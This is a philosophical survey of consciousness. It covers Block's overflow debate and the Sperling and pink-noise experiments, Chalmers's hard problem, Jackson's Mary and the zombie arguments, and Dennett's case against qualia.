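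Block argues that these people experience more than they have access to, or that experience "overflows" access. He relies on Bernard Baars's theory that a content becomes available to reasoning, speech and memory when it enters a shared "global workspace". For visual information, this workspace seems to hold about four items, but people say they see eight or more. Block is more cautious here than in 1995. He concedes that all the letters are accessible in a broad sense, because the right cue can bring any of them into the workspace. He claims only that they are not all in the workspace at once, and that experience has a larger capacity than the workspace does.

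Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache think people in these experiments are wrong about what they experience. On their view, people experience only what is in the workspace, but think they were experiencing all the letters because they can bring in any letter by attending to it. Block calls this the refrigerator light illusion, after someone who thinks the light in the fridge is always on because it is on whenever he looks.

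People certainly make mistakes of this kind. In one set of experiments, a computer tracked readers' eyes and scrambled all the text on the screen except for a few letters to the left of where they were looking and about 15 to the right. The readers thought the whole page was normal. Block thinks such mistakes are largely mistakes of thought, in which readers suppose they took in the page at a single glance when they actually built up their impression of it bit by bit. In Sperling's experiment, by contrast, people sense that the letters slip away before they can get hold of them, which seems to Block more like perceiving than thinking. He adds that people say they see all the letters even when nobody has asked them to pick any out, so their impression can't come from how easily they pick letters out.

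He also cites a test without cues by Geoffrey Loftus and colleagues. They showed people 12 dots from a five-by-five grid, then another 12, and asked which position had been empty. People's success at finding it closely matched their reports that the two halves had looked like one complete grid. This is good evidence that people can judge how long an image seems to last, but weaker evidence about Sperling's letters, because someone can see where a pattern has a gap without having a detailed experience of every item in it.

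Block's last step draws on neuroscience. The brain areas that limit working memory are towards the front, while the activity that he thinks underlies visual experience is towards the back. Strong activity at the back sometimes fails to trigger the front. Block says we can explain why people experience more than they can report if that activity is experience, but not if experience also requires the front. He takes this fit between the psychology and the neuroscience as a reason to believe that access is not part of experience. But the argument depends on people experiencing more than they have access to. Dehaene's side denies that they do, and so has nothing here to explain.

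### Could anyone test this?

Block discusses a patient called G.K., who could identify a face on his left when it was the only thing in view, but said he didn't see it when there was also something on his right. The part of G.K.'s brain that responds to faces was almost as active when he denied seeing the face as when he reported it. Either he had an experience he didn't know about, or the activity was not enough for an experience, and he would deny seeing the face under either explanation. Block thinks that someone deciding whether to remove a feeding tube from a relative in a vegetative state could reasonably care whether the relative has experiences, even if the relative has no access to them.

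Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett argued in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011) that science can't investigate experience apart from all access. They imagined surgeons who disconnect the colour-processing areas of a patient's brain from the rest of it but leave those areas working normally. The patient looks at a red apple and says he sees no colour. A theorist who believes in experience without access could insist that there is still an experience of red somewhere in his brain, and no possible observation would prove her wrong.

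Block had answered a similar worry in 2007 by comparing experience to water. We know what water is like in places too distant for us to observe, because the best theory of the water we can observe applies there too. In the same way, he thinks, the best overall theory of experience could tell us about experiences that nobody can report. He admits that the cases differ, because we are sure from the start that our access to water isn't part of what water is, but we are not sure of this about experience.

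Ian Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction* (2026), points out that Block needs much less than an experience that could never influence behaviour. This seems right for Sperling's letters, any of which could affect what a person says if the right tone sounded. Cohen and Dennett's objection is more damaging to the suggestion that G.K. might have experiences he can never find out about.

Phillips first published his own objection to the evidence in 2011. Block assumes that the tone only selects from what the person has already experienced. But the brain takes time to settle what we experience, and a tone that comes soon after the letters might affect the result. Perhaps a high tone makes someone experience the top row in detail, and a low tone would have done the same for the bottom row. Then she could report whichever row the tone indicated without ever experiencing all the rows in detail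 at once. Claire Sergent and colleagues later gave this idea some support when they found that a cue given after a stimulus had gone could still make people consciously see it.

Applying this to a delay of four seconds would be implausible, but for long delays an opponent can say that the person stored the shapes unconsciously and the cue retrieved them. Phillips thinks the studies meant to show that experience requires access have the same weakness, so he does not draw that conclusion.

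### The noise that nobody heard

In *Experiencing without knowing?*, Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) based an experiment on a case similar to Block's drill, a refrigerator whose hum you notice only when it stops. In each of 48 trials, a participant heard a tone and two recognisable sounds, such as a siren and a barking dog. Two thirds of the trials also included faint pink noise, a steady hiss. The other sounds stopped one by one while the participant answered questions such as "do you hear cats?", until only the hiss was left. The experimenters then asked whether she could hear anything, switched off the hiss and asked whether she had noticed a change. Finally, they played two different hisses and asked which one had been in the trial.

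The trials that matter are those in which someone said she heard nothing and then noticed the noise stop. Among all 103 participants, this happened in 12.3% of the trials with pink noise. In 67.7% they heard the noise while it was playing, and in 20.0% they noticed neither the noise nor the change. The main analysis used only the 40 people who had at least four of the critical trials. Converting the paper's odds into percentages gives these approximate results for choosing the right noise, where guessing would give 50%:

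| What the participant noticed | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The noise while it was playing | 82% |
| Only that the noise had stopped | 71% |
| Nothing | 54% (not reliably above chance) |

Amir and colleagues conclude that on the critical trials participants had experienced the noise without having access to it at the time. One advantage over Block's drill example is that the experimenters asked participants directly whether they could hear anything, so the participants hadn't simply failed to pay attention or forgotten.

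A second experiment tested whether people could work out the answer just from hearing the noise stop. Another 40 participants heard bursts of pink noise lasting 30, 40 or 50 milliseconds at the end of a tone. Even when they said they had heard something, they did no better than chance on the two shorter bursts and were right only about 58% of the time on the longest.

Unconscious processing is harder to rule out. Amir and colleagues argue that the noise was the same whether or not people noticed it stop, so unconscious processing should have been the same too, but people did better when they noticed. That difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), in the 20 people who also had enough trials in which they noticed nothing. Unconscious processing may still have varied, because attention and adaptation change from one trial to the next even when the sound does not. Someone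 whose brain registered the noise more strongly on one trial might be more likely to notice it stop and better at recognising it afterwards, without having experienced it while it was playing. The second experiment doesn't exclude this, because a 50-millisecond burst gives the brain much less to store than a noise that lasts for the whole trial. The researchers say that someone could always maintain that the processing was unconscious, and that ruling this out may be impossible.

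Two years later one of them, Liad Mudrik, proposed to classify such cases differently. Mudrik and colleagues now hold that phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness are two conditions a state must meet to be conscious, rather than two types of consciousness. The brain must encode the information in a format that could feel like something, and other systems must have access to it. On this view, the participants processed the hiss unconsciously while it was playing and became conscious of it only afterwards, when they gained access to it.

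They distinguish access from report, and for access they require only that a content have some minimal influence on the rest of the system, so they do not conclude that experience is sparse. Someone in Sperling's experiment could have access to every letter in this sense and still be able to name only four. If so, she would be right that she saw them all, and Block would be wrong that her experience went beyond her access. But this is a weaker kind of access than the one Block defined in 1995, so part of the disagreement is about how much a system must be able to do with a content before we call it "access".

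Phillips defends Block's distinction against this proposal, although he has long criticised the evidence for overflow. He says Block could easily restate his view in terms of two conditions, that there is something it is like to be in a state and that the state's content is cognitively available. Block thinks a state can meet the first without the second. That might be false, but nobody can show this by redefining "conscious". Phillips calls the proposal "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace", because researchers who think experience doesn't need access would have to give up their view to accept it.

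Phillips seems right about this. Mudrik and colleagues themselves agree that the two concepts differ. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone has ever had an experience without access to it, and no experiment has settled that. According to the 2021 review *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion*, Morten Overgaard thinks that overflow is possible, but that existing data do not demonstrate it and doing so would be very hard. In each experiment, the participants eventually show that they had information about the letters, the rectangles or the hiss. Block's side says that they experienced these things before they had access to them, and his critics say that they stored the information unconsciously or that the cue changed what they experienced. Block prefers his explanation mainly because people in Sperling's experiment say they saw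 all the letters. He would overrule them if there were evidence that they are mistaken, but he does not think his critics have produced any.

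## Chalmers: the physical facts do not explain experience

Block thinks experience differs from access to information but could still turn out to be physiological. David Chalmers draws much the same distinction but argues that no physical account of the brain can explain experience.

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers separates two concepts of mind. On the psychological concept, a mental state is whatever plays a certain part in causing behaviour, while on the phenomenal concept it is a state that feels a certain way. The word "pain" can mean either the state that injury produces and that makes us pull away, or the hurting itself. The two nearly always occur together, so it is easy to explain one and think you have explained the other.

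In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) suggests keeping the word "consciousness" for experience and calling the psychological side "awareness", which is close to Block's access consciousness. He complains that papers on consciousness often open with the mystery of subjective feeling, then explain something like our ability to report our mental states, and conclude that consciousness is not so mysterious after all.

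Chalmers mentions "qualia" only in passing there, as a term that people sometimes use for the same thing, and finds it "more natural to speak of 'conscious experience' or simply 'experience'". In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) defines qualia more exactly as the "properties that characterize conscious states according to what it is like to have them". Strictly, then, an experience is a state and a quale is one of its properties, although little in his arguments depends on the difference. He adds that the definition does not require qualia to be intrinsic or non-representational. This is the broad sense of the word, which a representationalist such as Tye could accept.

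### The hard problem

Chalmers calls some problems about consciousness "easy", although he expects them to take a century or two to solve. They include explaining how the brain tells stimuli apart, combines information, reports its own states and controls behaviour. He calls them easy because we know what would solve them. We explain how a system performs a function by describing a mechanism that performs it.

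Biologists explained the gene in this way. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but still wants to know how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". Someone who accepts a complete account of how the brain distinguishes colours and reports them, but still asks why seeing red feels like anything, doesn't seem to have misunderstood any word. The hard problem is to explain why experience occurs when the brain performs all these functions. Joseph Levine had called this difficulty the "explanatory gap" in 1983.

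Chalmers tests theories of the time by asking why the processes they describe are accompanied by experience. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that consciousness is based on oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex. These might explain how the brain combines the colour and shape of an object, but not why combining them should feel like anything. Koch had told an interviewer in 1992 that he preferred to leave subjective feelings aside and study visual awareness. Baars's global workspace theory may likewise explain how information becomes available throughout the brain, but we can still ask why that information is experienced.

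A general argument underlies these examples. Physical theories describe structure, such as the arrangement of particles in space, and dynamics, or how that structure changes. We can deduce only more facts about structure and dynamics from such descriptions, however surprising those facts are. If explaining structure and function is not enough to explain experience, no physical account can explain it, including those that appeal to chaos, quantum mechanics or some future physics.

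Dennett compares Chalmers to a vitalist who insists that there is a hard problem of *life* beyond explaining reproduction, growth and other functions. Chalmers replies that vitalists generally agreed that these functions were what needed explaining, and doubted only that a physical mechanism could perform them. When biochemists found the mechanisms, the doubts disappeared. The vitalist C. D. Broad thought that "being alive" just means behaving in certain ways, but he did not think this about consciousness.

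This answers the historical comparison, but it doesn't prove that consciousness leaves something further to explain. Dennett could say that the vitalists were right about what needed explaining and that Chalmers is wrong about it. Chalmers concedes that he has no argument for the existence of experience in his sense, and relies on "a sort of observation" and on answers to objections.

### What Mary learns

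The best-known illustration of the gap comes from the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) calls himself a "qualia freak". He thought it obvious that nothing physical captures the smell of a rose, but he knew this would not persuade anyone who found it less obvious. He therefore looked for premises that more people would accept.

Frank Jackson begins with Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups and always puts the same tomatoes in each. To Fred, the two groups differ in colour as much as yellow differs from blue. We could find out everything about his eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour is like. Mary, likewise, doesn't know what ordinary colours are like. She is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. One day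 she leaves the room and sees something red.

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, states the argument roughly like this:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. There is still something about other people that she doesn't know, since she finds it out only when she leaves the room.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physicalist's account leaves out.

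The argument concerns other people's experiences because nobody would expect Mary to know about her own experience of red before she has had one. Tomatoes looked a certain way to other people all along, and she didn't know which way. Jackson's objection also differs from the one he finds in Nagel. He objects that we don't know about a property of Fred's experience, rather than that we can't know what it is like to *be* Fred.

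Paul Churchland objected that the argument seems to refute dualism, the view that qualia are non-physical, as well as physicalism. Mary would still learn something on her release even if she had also watched lectures by a dualist. Jackson replies that you can learn physics from black-and-white television, but dualists never said you could learn everything about qualia that way. Some physicalists deny that you can learn every physical fact that way either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Owen Flanagan holds that Mary's case shows only that the language of physical science can't express every physical fact. This view makes it harder to say why the remaining facts count as physical.

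Most people share Jackson's intuition. In a 2022 survey of non-philosophers, 82% said that Mary, while still in the room, would not know what it is like to see red. Dennett thought the intuition was worthless. In a passage of his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, which the blogger Johann (2010) reproduces, Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana. She recognizes the trick at once, because she has worked out in advance how blue and yellow would each affect her. Dennett argues that nobody really imagines her having *all* the physical information. People imagine only that she knows a great deal, and such a person would of course learn something.

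According to the encyclopedia entry *Knowledge Argument*, defenders reply that we only need to understand what kind of knowledge Mary has, not imagine having it all. The banana story also shows less than it seems to, because a person who had never tasted quinine might identify it by the face she found herself pulling, without having known how it would taste. Dennett would reply that complete knowledge of her reactions leaves nothing about the taste to learn, but he still needs to show this.

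His doubt about our imagination is harder to dismiss. Perhaps some physical fact that we have never thought of would tell Mary what red is like. Chalmers can answer that any such fact would concern structure and dynamics, and so would not tell her. But Tom McClelland points out that if we already have good reason to think a completed science would leave experience out, that reason is enough to defeat physicalism without Mary. He seems to be right. Mary illustrates the gap vividly, but the case against physicalism rests mainly on the argument about structure and function.

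David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine the experience of red without learning any fact, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill. Jackson objected by supposing that Mary once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing a tomato, she thinks she knows what other people experience, then worries that she is generalising from her own case alone. She can't be worrying about her abilities, because she has those whatever she decides about other people.

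Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises a different problem. Someone staring at a rose of a very specific shade, red-17, knows what it is like to see that shade, but later she can't tell it from red-18 or imagine it accurately. In Earl Conee's example, Martha has never tried to imagine cherry red, but she could, because she knows that it lies midway between two reds she has seen. She has the ability but doesn't yet know what cherry red is like. These cases suggest that the abilities usually come with the knowledge but are not the same thing.

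More physicalists say that Mary gains a new *concept*. A person can know that Cicero was an orator without knowing that Tully was, even though Cicero and Tully are the same man. Similarly, Mary may have known about the experience of red in neuroscientific terms and now think of it through a "phenomenal concept", which she could acquire only by having the experience. On this view, she learns something in the everyday sense, but it is a fact she already knew under a different concept. Whether this reply works depends on whether physicalists can explain such concepts, which is also the main difficulty in the argument about zombies.

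### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson later decided that his argument fails. In 1982 he had held that qualia have no effects in the physical world. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he points out that what we know about seeing red comes from the traces such experiences leave in memory, and he accepts that Mary's change from not knowing to knowing has a complete physical explanation. He argues that our opinions should not go beyond what we need to explain how we came to hold them. If purely physical causes produce Mary's new belief, that belief gives her no reason to believe in anything non-physical.

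In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson tries to explain why the argument seemed so compelling. He now thinks that an experience of red represents something as red, and that the striking redness is part of what the experience represents, not a property of the experience. An experience can represent a property that nothing has, just as people can believe in fairies when there are none. Colour vision lets us learn complicated facts quickly, such as how the light from ripe fruit compares with the light from leaves. We usually learn such facts only by piecing information together, so when we get them at a glance, they seem to be about a simple, intrinsic feature. No physical feature fits that description, so we take redness to be non-physical.

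Jackson therefore agrees with Lewis and Nemirow that Mary gains only abilities, but he says he can't see how anyone could have known this without representationalism. He has to explain why seeing a red ball feels different from believing that one is there. He answers that experience represents many things at once, inseparably and immediately, and has its own role in changing our beliefs. If a state does all this, he says, "we get the phenomenology for free".

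Chalmers says that "representing" something is ambiguous. It may mean responding to the thing and behaving appropriately, which we can explain physically, but that leaves open why there is any experience. Or it may mean having a conscious experience *as of* the thing, and then we haven't explained representation physically. He also answers the argument about causes by saying that an experience of red need not cause Mary's belief about it, because it can be part of the belief. This would connect the experience and the belief more closely than a cause and its effect, but it requires beliefs that are not wholly physical, which Jackson no longer accepts.

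### Can we conceive of zombies?

A philosophical zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. It behaves as she does and its brain goes through the same processes. The argument had several earlier versions, and Chalmers states it in this way:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is non-physical.
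4. So consciousness is non-physical.

Chalmers thinks that zombies do not exist and are probably impossible under the actual laws of nature. He argues from imagined cases of "fading" and "dancing" qualia that anything organised as we are would share our experiences. When he calls zombies "metaphysically possible", he means that a zombie world could have existed, perhaps with different laws. He uses an image from Saul Kripke to explain what follows. If God could have made a zombie world, then after creating all the physical processes in our world, God had more work to do to add consciousness.

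The inference that physicalism is false if zombies are possible is fairly secure, because physicalism rules out a world that matches ours physically but lacks consciousness. So critics usually deny either that zombies are conceivable or that being conceivable makes them possible. Jackson avoided the argument in 1982 because some people sincerely denied that zombies were possible. He noted that Robert Kirk, who had used such an argument in 1974, had doubts by 1979.

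"Conceivable" here means that the description contains no contradiction, not even one that only a perfect reasoner would find. Whether we can picture what it describes does not matter. Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, denies that zombies are conceivable in this sense. He says that claiming to remove consciousness while keeping all of its functions is like claiming to remove health while keeping every bodily function and power, because nothing is then left to remove.

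Chalmers can agree that health, like life, is a matter of how the body works. But he and Dennett disagree about whether consciousness is like health, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. Some who share Dennett's position say that consciousness does not exist, and others say that it exists and consists of functions. Chalmers regards this as a difference in terminology.

Zombies also raise a problem for Chalmers. His zombie twin would say "I am conscious" and write the same books, and the same physical mechanisms would produce its words. In an answer quoted in a handout from the Oxford Philosophical Society, Chalmers says that his belief rests partly on direct evidence, his experience, which the zombie lacks. He adds that the zombie doesn't even have the same belief, since experience helps to make the belief what it is. This answer is consistent and explains how he could be right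 and his twin wrong. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether people have such evidence, because the twin would give the same answer. Chalmers later called the task of explaining why we say such things about consciousness the "meta-problem" of consciousness.

Other physicalists admit that zombies are conceivable now but expect them to become inconceivable as science advances. Nagel's comparison with an early Greek who is told that matter is energy encourages this hope. Chalmers thinks this position is unstable because, for the reasons he gave before, learning more about structure and dynamics will not make zombies inconceivable. Learning about the structure of experience itself, such as the fact that orange is more like red than like green, will not do so either, because we can conceive of something with the same abstract pattern of similarities and no experience at all. So he thinks these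 physicalists must eventually join Dennett, hold that zombies are conceivable but impossible, or accept that there is more to matter than structure and dynamics.

### From conceivable to possible

People can apparently conceive of things that are impossible. Kripke argued that water is necessarily H2O, so a liquid made of anything else would not be water. Yet nobody could have discovered this by reasoning alone, and we can coherently suppose that the chemists were wrong. Zombies might likewise be conceivable but impossible.

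Chalmers's answer uses two-dimensional semantics, a theory about how sentences apply to imagined worlds. Imagine a world where the clear liquid in rivers and seas is not H2O but some other compound, XYZ. There are two ways to think about it:

- We can suppose that *our* world turns out to be like this. In that case, water is XYZ, and it is true that water is not H2O.
- We can accept that the water in our world is H2O and treat the imagined world as an alternative to ours. In that case, XYZ only resembles water, and it is still false that water is not H2O.

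Someone who conceives of water not being H2O therefore has a possible world in mind. Her only mistake would be to describe it as an alternative to ours in which *water* has a different composition. Chalmers thinks that, in general, if reasoning alone can't rule out a statement, some possible world would make it true if that world turned out to be ours. He uses this principle instead of the simpler claim that whatever is conceivable is possible.

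If zombies are conceivable, the principle implies that there is a possible world such that, if it turned out to be ours, all the physical truths would hold and nobody would be conscious. To refute physicalism, Chalmers also needs this description to be correct when we consider that world as an *alternative* to ours. The two ways of describing a world can differ about water, because something can look and behave like water without being water. He thinks they agree about whether a world contains consciousness, because nothing can feel conscious without being conscious.

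Physical terms might work more like "water". Perhaps "mass" refers to whatever underlying property makes things resist acceleration in our world. The imagined world could then have the same physical structure as ours but different underlying properties, in which case it wouldn't be a true physical duplicate. Chalmers allows for this, so he concludes that either physicalism is false or consciousness depends on an inner nature of matter that physics does not describe.

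Brian Loar resists the argument by denying that zombies are possible, though he accepts that they are conceivable. Chalmers attributes the same position to Block and Tye. Loar compares phenomenal concepts to the concepts we use to recognise things. A walker who knows no botany may recognise a mushroom as "that kind again", and a botanist may have a technical name for the same species. The walker recognises the mushroom by its look, which is distinct from its species. According to Loar, we recognise pain directly, without anything like the look in between, and what we recognise is a physical property. Because the concept of pain works so differently from the concepts of neuroscience, we can't reason from one to the other, so zombies will seem possible even if they are not.

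Chalmers objects that we understand how the walker and the botanist can be thinking of the same species because the species has a look by which the walker recognizes it. If we take away the look, he argues, we lose our reason to believe that a recognitional concept and a scientific one could refer to the same thing. Loar would then be assuming that pain is a physical property instead of explaining how it could be one.

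Chalmers also argues that if experiences were identical to brain states, the identity would be unlike any other we know. From a complete physical description of the world, Mary could deduce where the water is and that it is H2O, but she could not deduce what red is like. Chalmers calls a necessary link that can't be deduced in this way a "strong necessity" and sees no reason to believe in one except to save physicalism. When scientists find a connection that they can't derive from anything more basic, they treat it as a law of nature connecting two different things.

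Jackson agrees with Chalmers on this point, even though he is now a physicalist. His example is the discovery that the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. This energy explains everything a hot gas does. Unless we already understand temperature as whatever explains that behavior, we could just as well conclude that gases have no temperature. He thinks physicalists must therefore say that Mary could work out what red is like from complete physical knowledge.

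Loar's position still seems defensible. The evidence for Chalmers's principle comes from things such as water and heat, which we pick out by how they seem or what they do. Loar predicts that experience will be an exception because we don't pick it out that way. It is fair to ask him for a reason to believe in this exception, but a long list of cases like water and heat doesn't show that he is wrong.

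### What Chalmers concludes

In 1995 Chalmers proposed treating experience as a basic feature of the world. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms, so James Clerk Maxwell and others added electric charge and new forces to physics. Chalmers wants to add experience in the same way, along with laws linking physical processes to the experiences they produce. He calls this view "naturalistic dualism". It is a form of property dualism, which does not posit a separate soul.

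A property dualist has to say whether experiences affect anything physical. If they do not, the pain of a burn plays no part in making someone pull her hand from the flame. Chalmers finds this view coherent but odd, because it seems lucky that what we say about our experiences matches them so well. If experiences do have physical effects, physics alone doesn't determine what happens. He set this option aside in 1996, partly because it seemed to conflict with physics, but by 2002 he thought that objection "much too glib". On the standard formulation of quantum mechanics, measurement makes a system in a combination of states settle into one of them. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement, and conscious observation might be what makes the system settle.

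The other possibility, the loophole in the zombie argument, is called Russellian monism. Bertrand Russell observed that physics describes how things are related and what they tend to do, but not what they are in themselves. It describes mass, for example, by the way massive things resist acceleration. Russellian monists suggest that the inner nature of matter consists of experiential properties, or of "protophenomenal" properties, which add up to experience in a brain but are not experiences themselves. Physics could then stay as it is, and experience would have effects because it is part of the nature of the things physics describes. The idea is close to Nagel's suggestion that thirst and its brain state are two aspects of one thing.

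Whether this view counts as physicalism depends on whether the inner nature of matter counts as physical. Chalmers says that the view may fit the letter of materialism but has the spirit of its opponents. The view also implies that qualia are intrinsic, because it holds that they are, or are made from, the inner nature of matter. His definition of qualia doesn't include this property, so he doesn't assume it when he says that there are qualia.

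The most serious difficulty for Russellian monism is the "combination problem". A person looking at a garden has one unified experience of its colours and shapes. It is hard to see how the inner natures of countless particles could add up to this rather than to many tiny, separate feelings. Chalmers knows of no solution. In 2002 he gave some credence to both kinds of property dualism and to Russellian monism. He found Russellian monism the most appealing in some ways, but largely for aesthetic reasons, and he was not sure how much those should count.

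## Dennett: there are no qualia

Chalmers relies on "a sort of observation" to establish that there is experience. Daniel Dennett thought that people who appeal to such observations have no clear idea what they are observing. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) set out to convince readers that there are no qualia. He meant the thesis seriously, but the title is ironic. His joke dictionary of philosophers' names defines "to quine", after W. V. Quine, as "to deny resolutely the existence or importance of something real or significant".

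Dennett accepts that people are conscious. Experience is real, he says, so it has properties. When orange juice tastes sweet to someone, something going on inside her makes that true. He denies only that any property of experience is special in the ways that qualia are supposed to be. He thinks it would be foolish to keep the word "qualia" for whatever properties experience turns out to have, just as it would be foolish for a biologist to use "élan vital", the old name for a supposed life force, to mean DNA, because the old confusions come with the words.

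Orange juice tastes less sweet after a mouthful of pancakes and maple syrup. Dennett sees no harm in saying that the way it tastes has changed, but he thinks it is a mistake to suppose that we could, even in principle, isolate "the way it tastes" from everything that causes it and everything it leads the drinker to think and do.

Dennett uses a wine-tasting machine to illustrate the idea he is attacking. Someone pours a sample into a funnel, sensors analyse the chemistry, and a computer types out "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot, though lacking in stamina". The machine might be more accurate and consistent than human tasters, but many people feel that it still wouldn't have what we have when we taste wine, and that no amount of further information-processing would supply it. Anyone who feels this believes in the qualia that Dennett wants to get rid of. The feeling has to include the part about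 further processing, because a functionalist can also agree that this particular machine experiences nothing, since it does so much less than a person does.

According to Dennett, the tradition holds that qualia are:

- ineffable, because nobody can tell another person exactly how something tastes or looks to her
- intrinsic, which seems to imply that they are simple and that we can't analyse them
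- private, because no test of behaviour or physiology could show whether two people's qualia are alike
- directly apprehensible in consciousness, because each person is immediately acquainted with her own

Dennett does not include infallibility among the four properties, and he says he knows of nobody who still defends it. He argues against the four with fifteen short examples that he calls "intuition pumps". He doesn't use formal arguments because they need well-defined concepts, and he thinks the everyday idea of qualia is not well defined.

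### Changed qualia or changed memories

John Locke wondered in 1690 whether two people who both call the sky blue might see different colours. Dennett argues that even perfect technology could not compare one person's qualia with another's. He imagines a machine, like the one in the film *Brainstorm*, that feeds one person's visual experience into another's brain. With her eyes closed, the second person correctly reports everything the first is looking at, except that she says the sky is yellow and the grass is red. This seems to prove that their qualia differ, but when a technician turns the machine's plug round, she says the sky is blue and the grass is green. The technician can choose the plug's orientation only by matching the two people's reports, which were the only evidence anyone had before the machine.

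Several philosophers tried to avoid this difficulty by imagining one person who has both experiences. In their example, you wake up one morning and the grass looks red and the sky looks yellow, though nobody else has noticed anything odd. Surgeons tampered with your neurons overnight. It seems you can tell just by looking around that your colour qualia have changed.

Dennett points out that the surgeons could have done this in two ways:

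- They could have inverted the signals early on, for instance in the optic nerve. This would change your qualia.
- They could have left those signals alone and altered the links to memory that you use to compare today's colours with yesterday's. Your qualia would be the same as ever, but they would strike you as different.

You would be equally astonished in either case, and you couldn't tell from your experience which operation you had had. Without outside help, then, you know no more about whether your own qualia have changed than about whether somebody else's have. Memory connects you with your past experiences much as the cable connected two people, and that connection is just as hard to check.

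### Chase and Sanborn

Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn have a more ordinary version of the problem. They are tasters at Maxwell House, where their job is to keep the coffee tasting the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they joined but no longer like it. Chase says the coffee tastes just as it did six years ago, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed. He thinks something has gone wrong with his taste buds, so the coffee no longer tastes the same to him.

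Either man could be wrong. Chase's qualia may have drifted too slowly for him to notice. Sanborn may be misremembering, like an adult who goes back to a childhood classroom and finds the desks surprisingly small. Or each man may have changed a little in both ways. Tests could help somewhat. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he sipped a few minutes ago, we have little reason to trust his memory of a taste from six years ago. Finding a fault in the pathways from Sanborn's taste buds would support his story.

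Dennett argues that such tests could settle only the extreme cases. What a taster says and does depends both on his qualia and on how he reacts to them, so his behaviour shows only the combined result. Dennett thinks physiology would not do much better. He imagines that surgeons cross the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. Chase slowly adapts, until he passes every test and his food preferences return to normal. Suppose physiologists discover that he adapted through a change in how his brain compares present tastes with remembered ones. If his qualia arise before this comparison, they are still abnormal and he has adjusted his memories to match. If they arise after it, they are back to normal. The physiologists can't tell where in the process his qualia arise, and Chase can't help them, because he would notice nothing wrong in either case.

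Chase knows that he used to like the coffee and now does not. But Dennett thinks anything Chase says about which part of him has changed is a guess until somebody tests it, like his opinion about whether he has a fever or only feels feverish.

### The dilemma

Chase assumes he can separate the taste of the coffee from his reaction to it. His wife tells him not to be silly, because disliking the coffee changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker might take her side. People call beer an acquired taste, but the drinker says nobody comes to like the flavour of the first sip. If beer still tasted like that to him, he would have given it up.

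If they are right, how something tastes to a person consists partly in her reactions, so it is a relational property, not an intrinsic one. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett to show that a property can seem intrinsic until we think about it more carefully. Phenol-thio-urea tastes very bitter to three quarters of humanity and of nothing to the rest. If only one of these groups had children, within a few generations the substance would be bitter to everyone or tasteless to everyone, without any change in the substance itself.

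Chase therefore has to choose between two ideas of a quale. If it is separate from his reactions, he can't tell by introspection whether it has stayed the same, and Dennett infers that Chase doesn't know it directly. If it includes his reactions, it is not intrinsic. Dennett calls this central to his case. He thinks our everyday idea of "that taste" combines the two, and that we don't notice because we seldom have to choose between them.

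Dennett applies the choice to himself by imagining a pill to cure his loathing of cauliflower. The person offering it promises that cauliflower will taste exactly as it always has, but that he will like the taste. He suspects this is a contradiction. He takes the pill anyway and it works, but he can't say whether it has changed the taste or only his attitude. Cauliflower doesn't taste like chocolate cake now, yet he is reluctant to say it tastes the way it used to.

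Dennett uses a real case to argue that there need not be a right answer, even one we can't find. Since the 1890s, psychologists have studied people who wear spectacles that turn the visual scene upside down, and after several days these people adapt very well. Dennett thinks we need not decide whether their visual field has turned the right way up again or the rest of the mind has turned over to match it, because a visual field is not upside down in itself, apart from how the person is disposed to react to it. But up and down in vision are plausibly a matter of how what we see connects with reaching and walking. It is less obvious that the bitterness of coffee is a matter of what the drinker is disposed to do. A believer in qualia can therefore accept what Dennett says about the spectacles and still think there is a right answer about the cauliflower.

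The beer example is also weaker than it looks. *The Qualities of Qualia* (de Léon 1997), which defends the four properties, follows the philosopher William Seager in pointing out that years of drinking may *cause* beer to taste different without being part of the taste. A hammer can change the shape of a nail, but the shape isn't a relation between the nail and the hammer. So even if Chase's wife is right that his dislike has changed the experience, the taste could still be intrinsic. Dennett needs the reactions to be part of the taste, and neither she nor the beer drinker shows that they are.

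### Does losing track of qualia mean not knowing them?

De Léon also denies that the surgery and coffee cases show that we lack direct knowledge of our qualia. They show that we can be wrong when we compare present qualia with past ones. To apprehend a quale directly is to be aware of it, without inference, while one has it, and believers in direct apprehension never claimed that we remember our qualia accurately. This is a good reply, because someone can see what colour her kitchen walls are today even if she has no idea whether they have yellowed over six years.

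Dennett had often heard people say that, whatever happens to their memories, they know how it is with them right now. He compares them to a man in Wittgenstein who says he knows how tall he is and proves it by laying his hand on top of his head. Dennett sees no point in claiming this knowledge if it doesn't help settle whether Chase or Sanborn is right. De Léon answers that we have no reason to expect knowledge of a present taste to explain why the taste has changed. Such knowledge also isn't as empty as the man's claim about his height. Someone who looks at a red patch next to a green one knows that they look different to her, even if she can't remember last year's colours.

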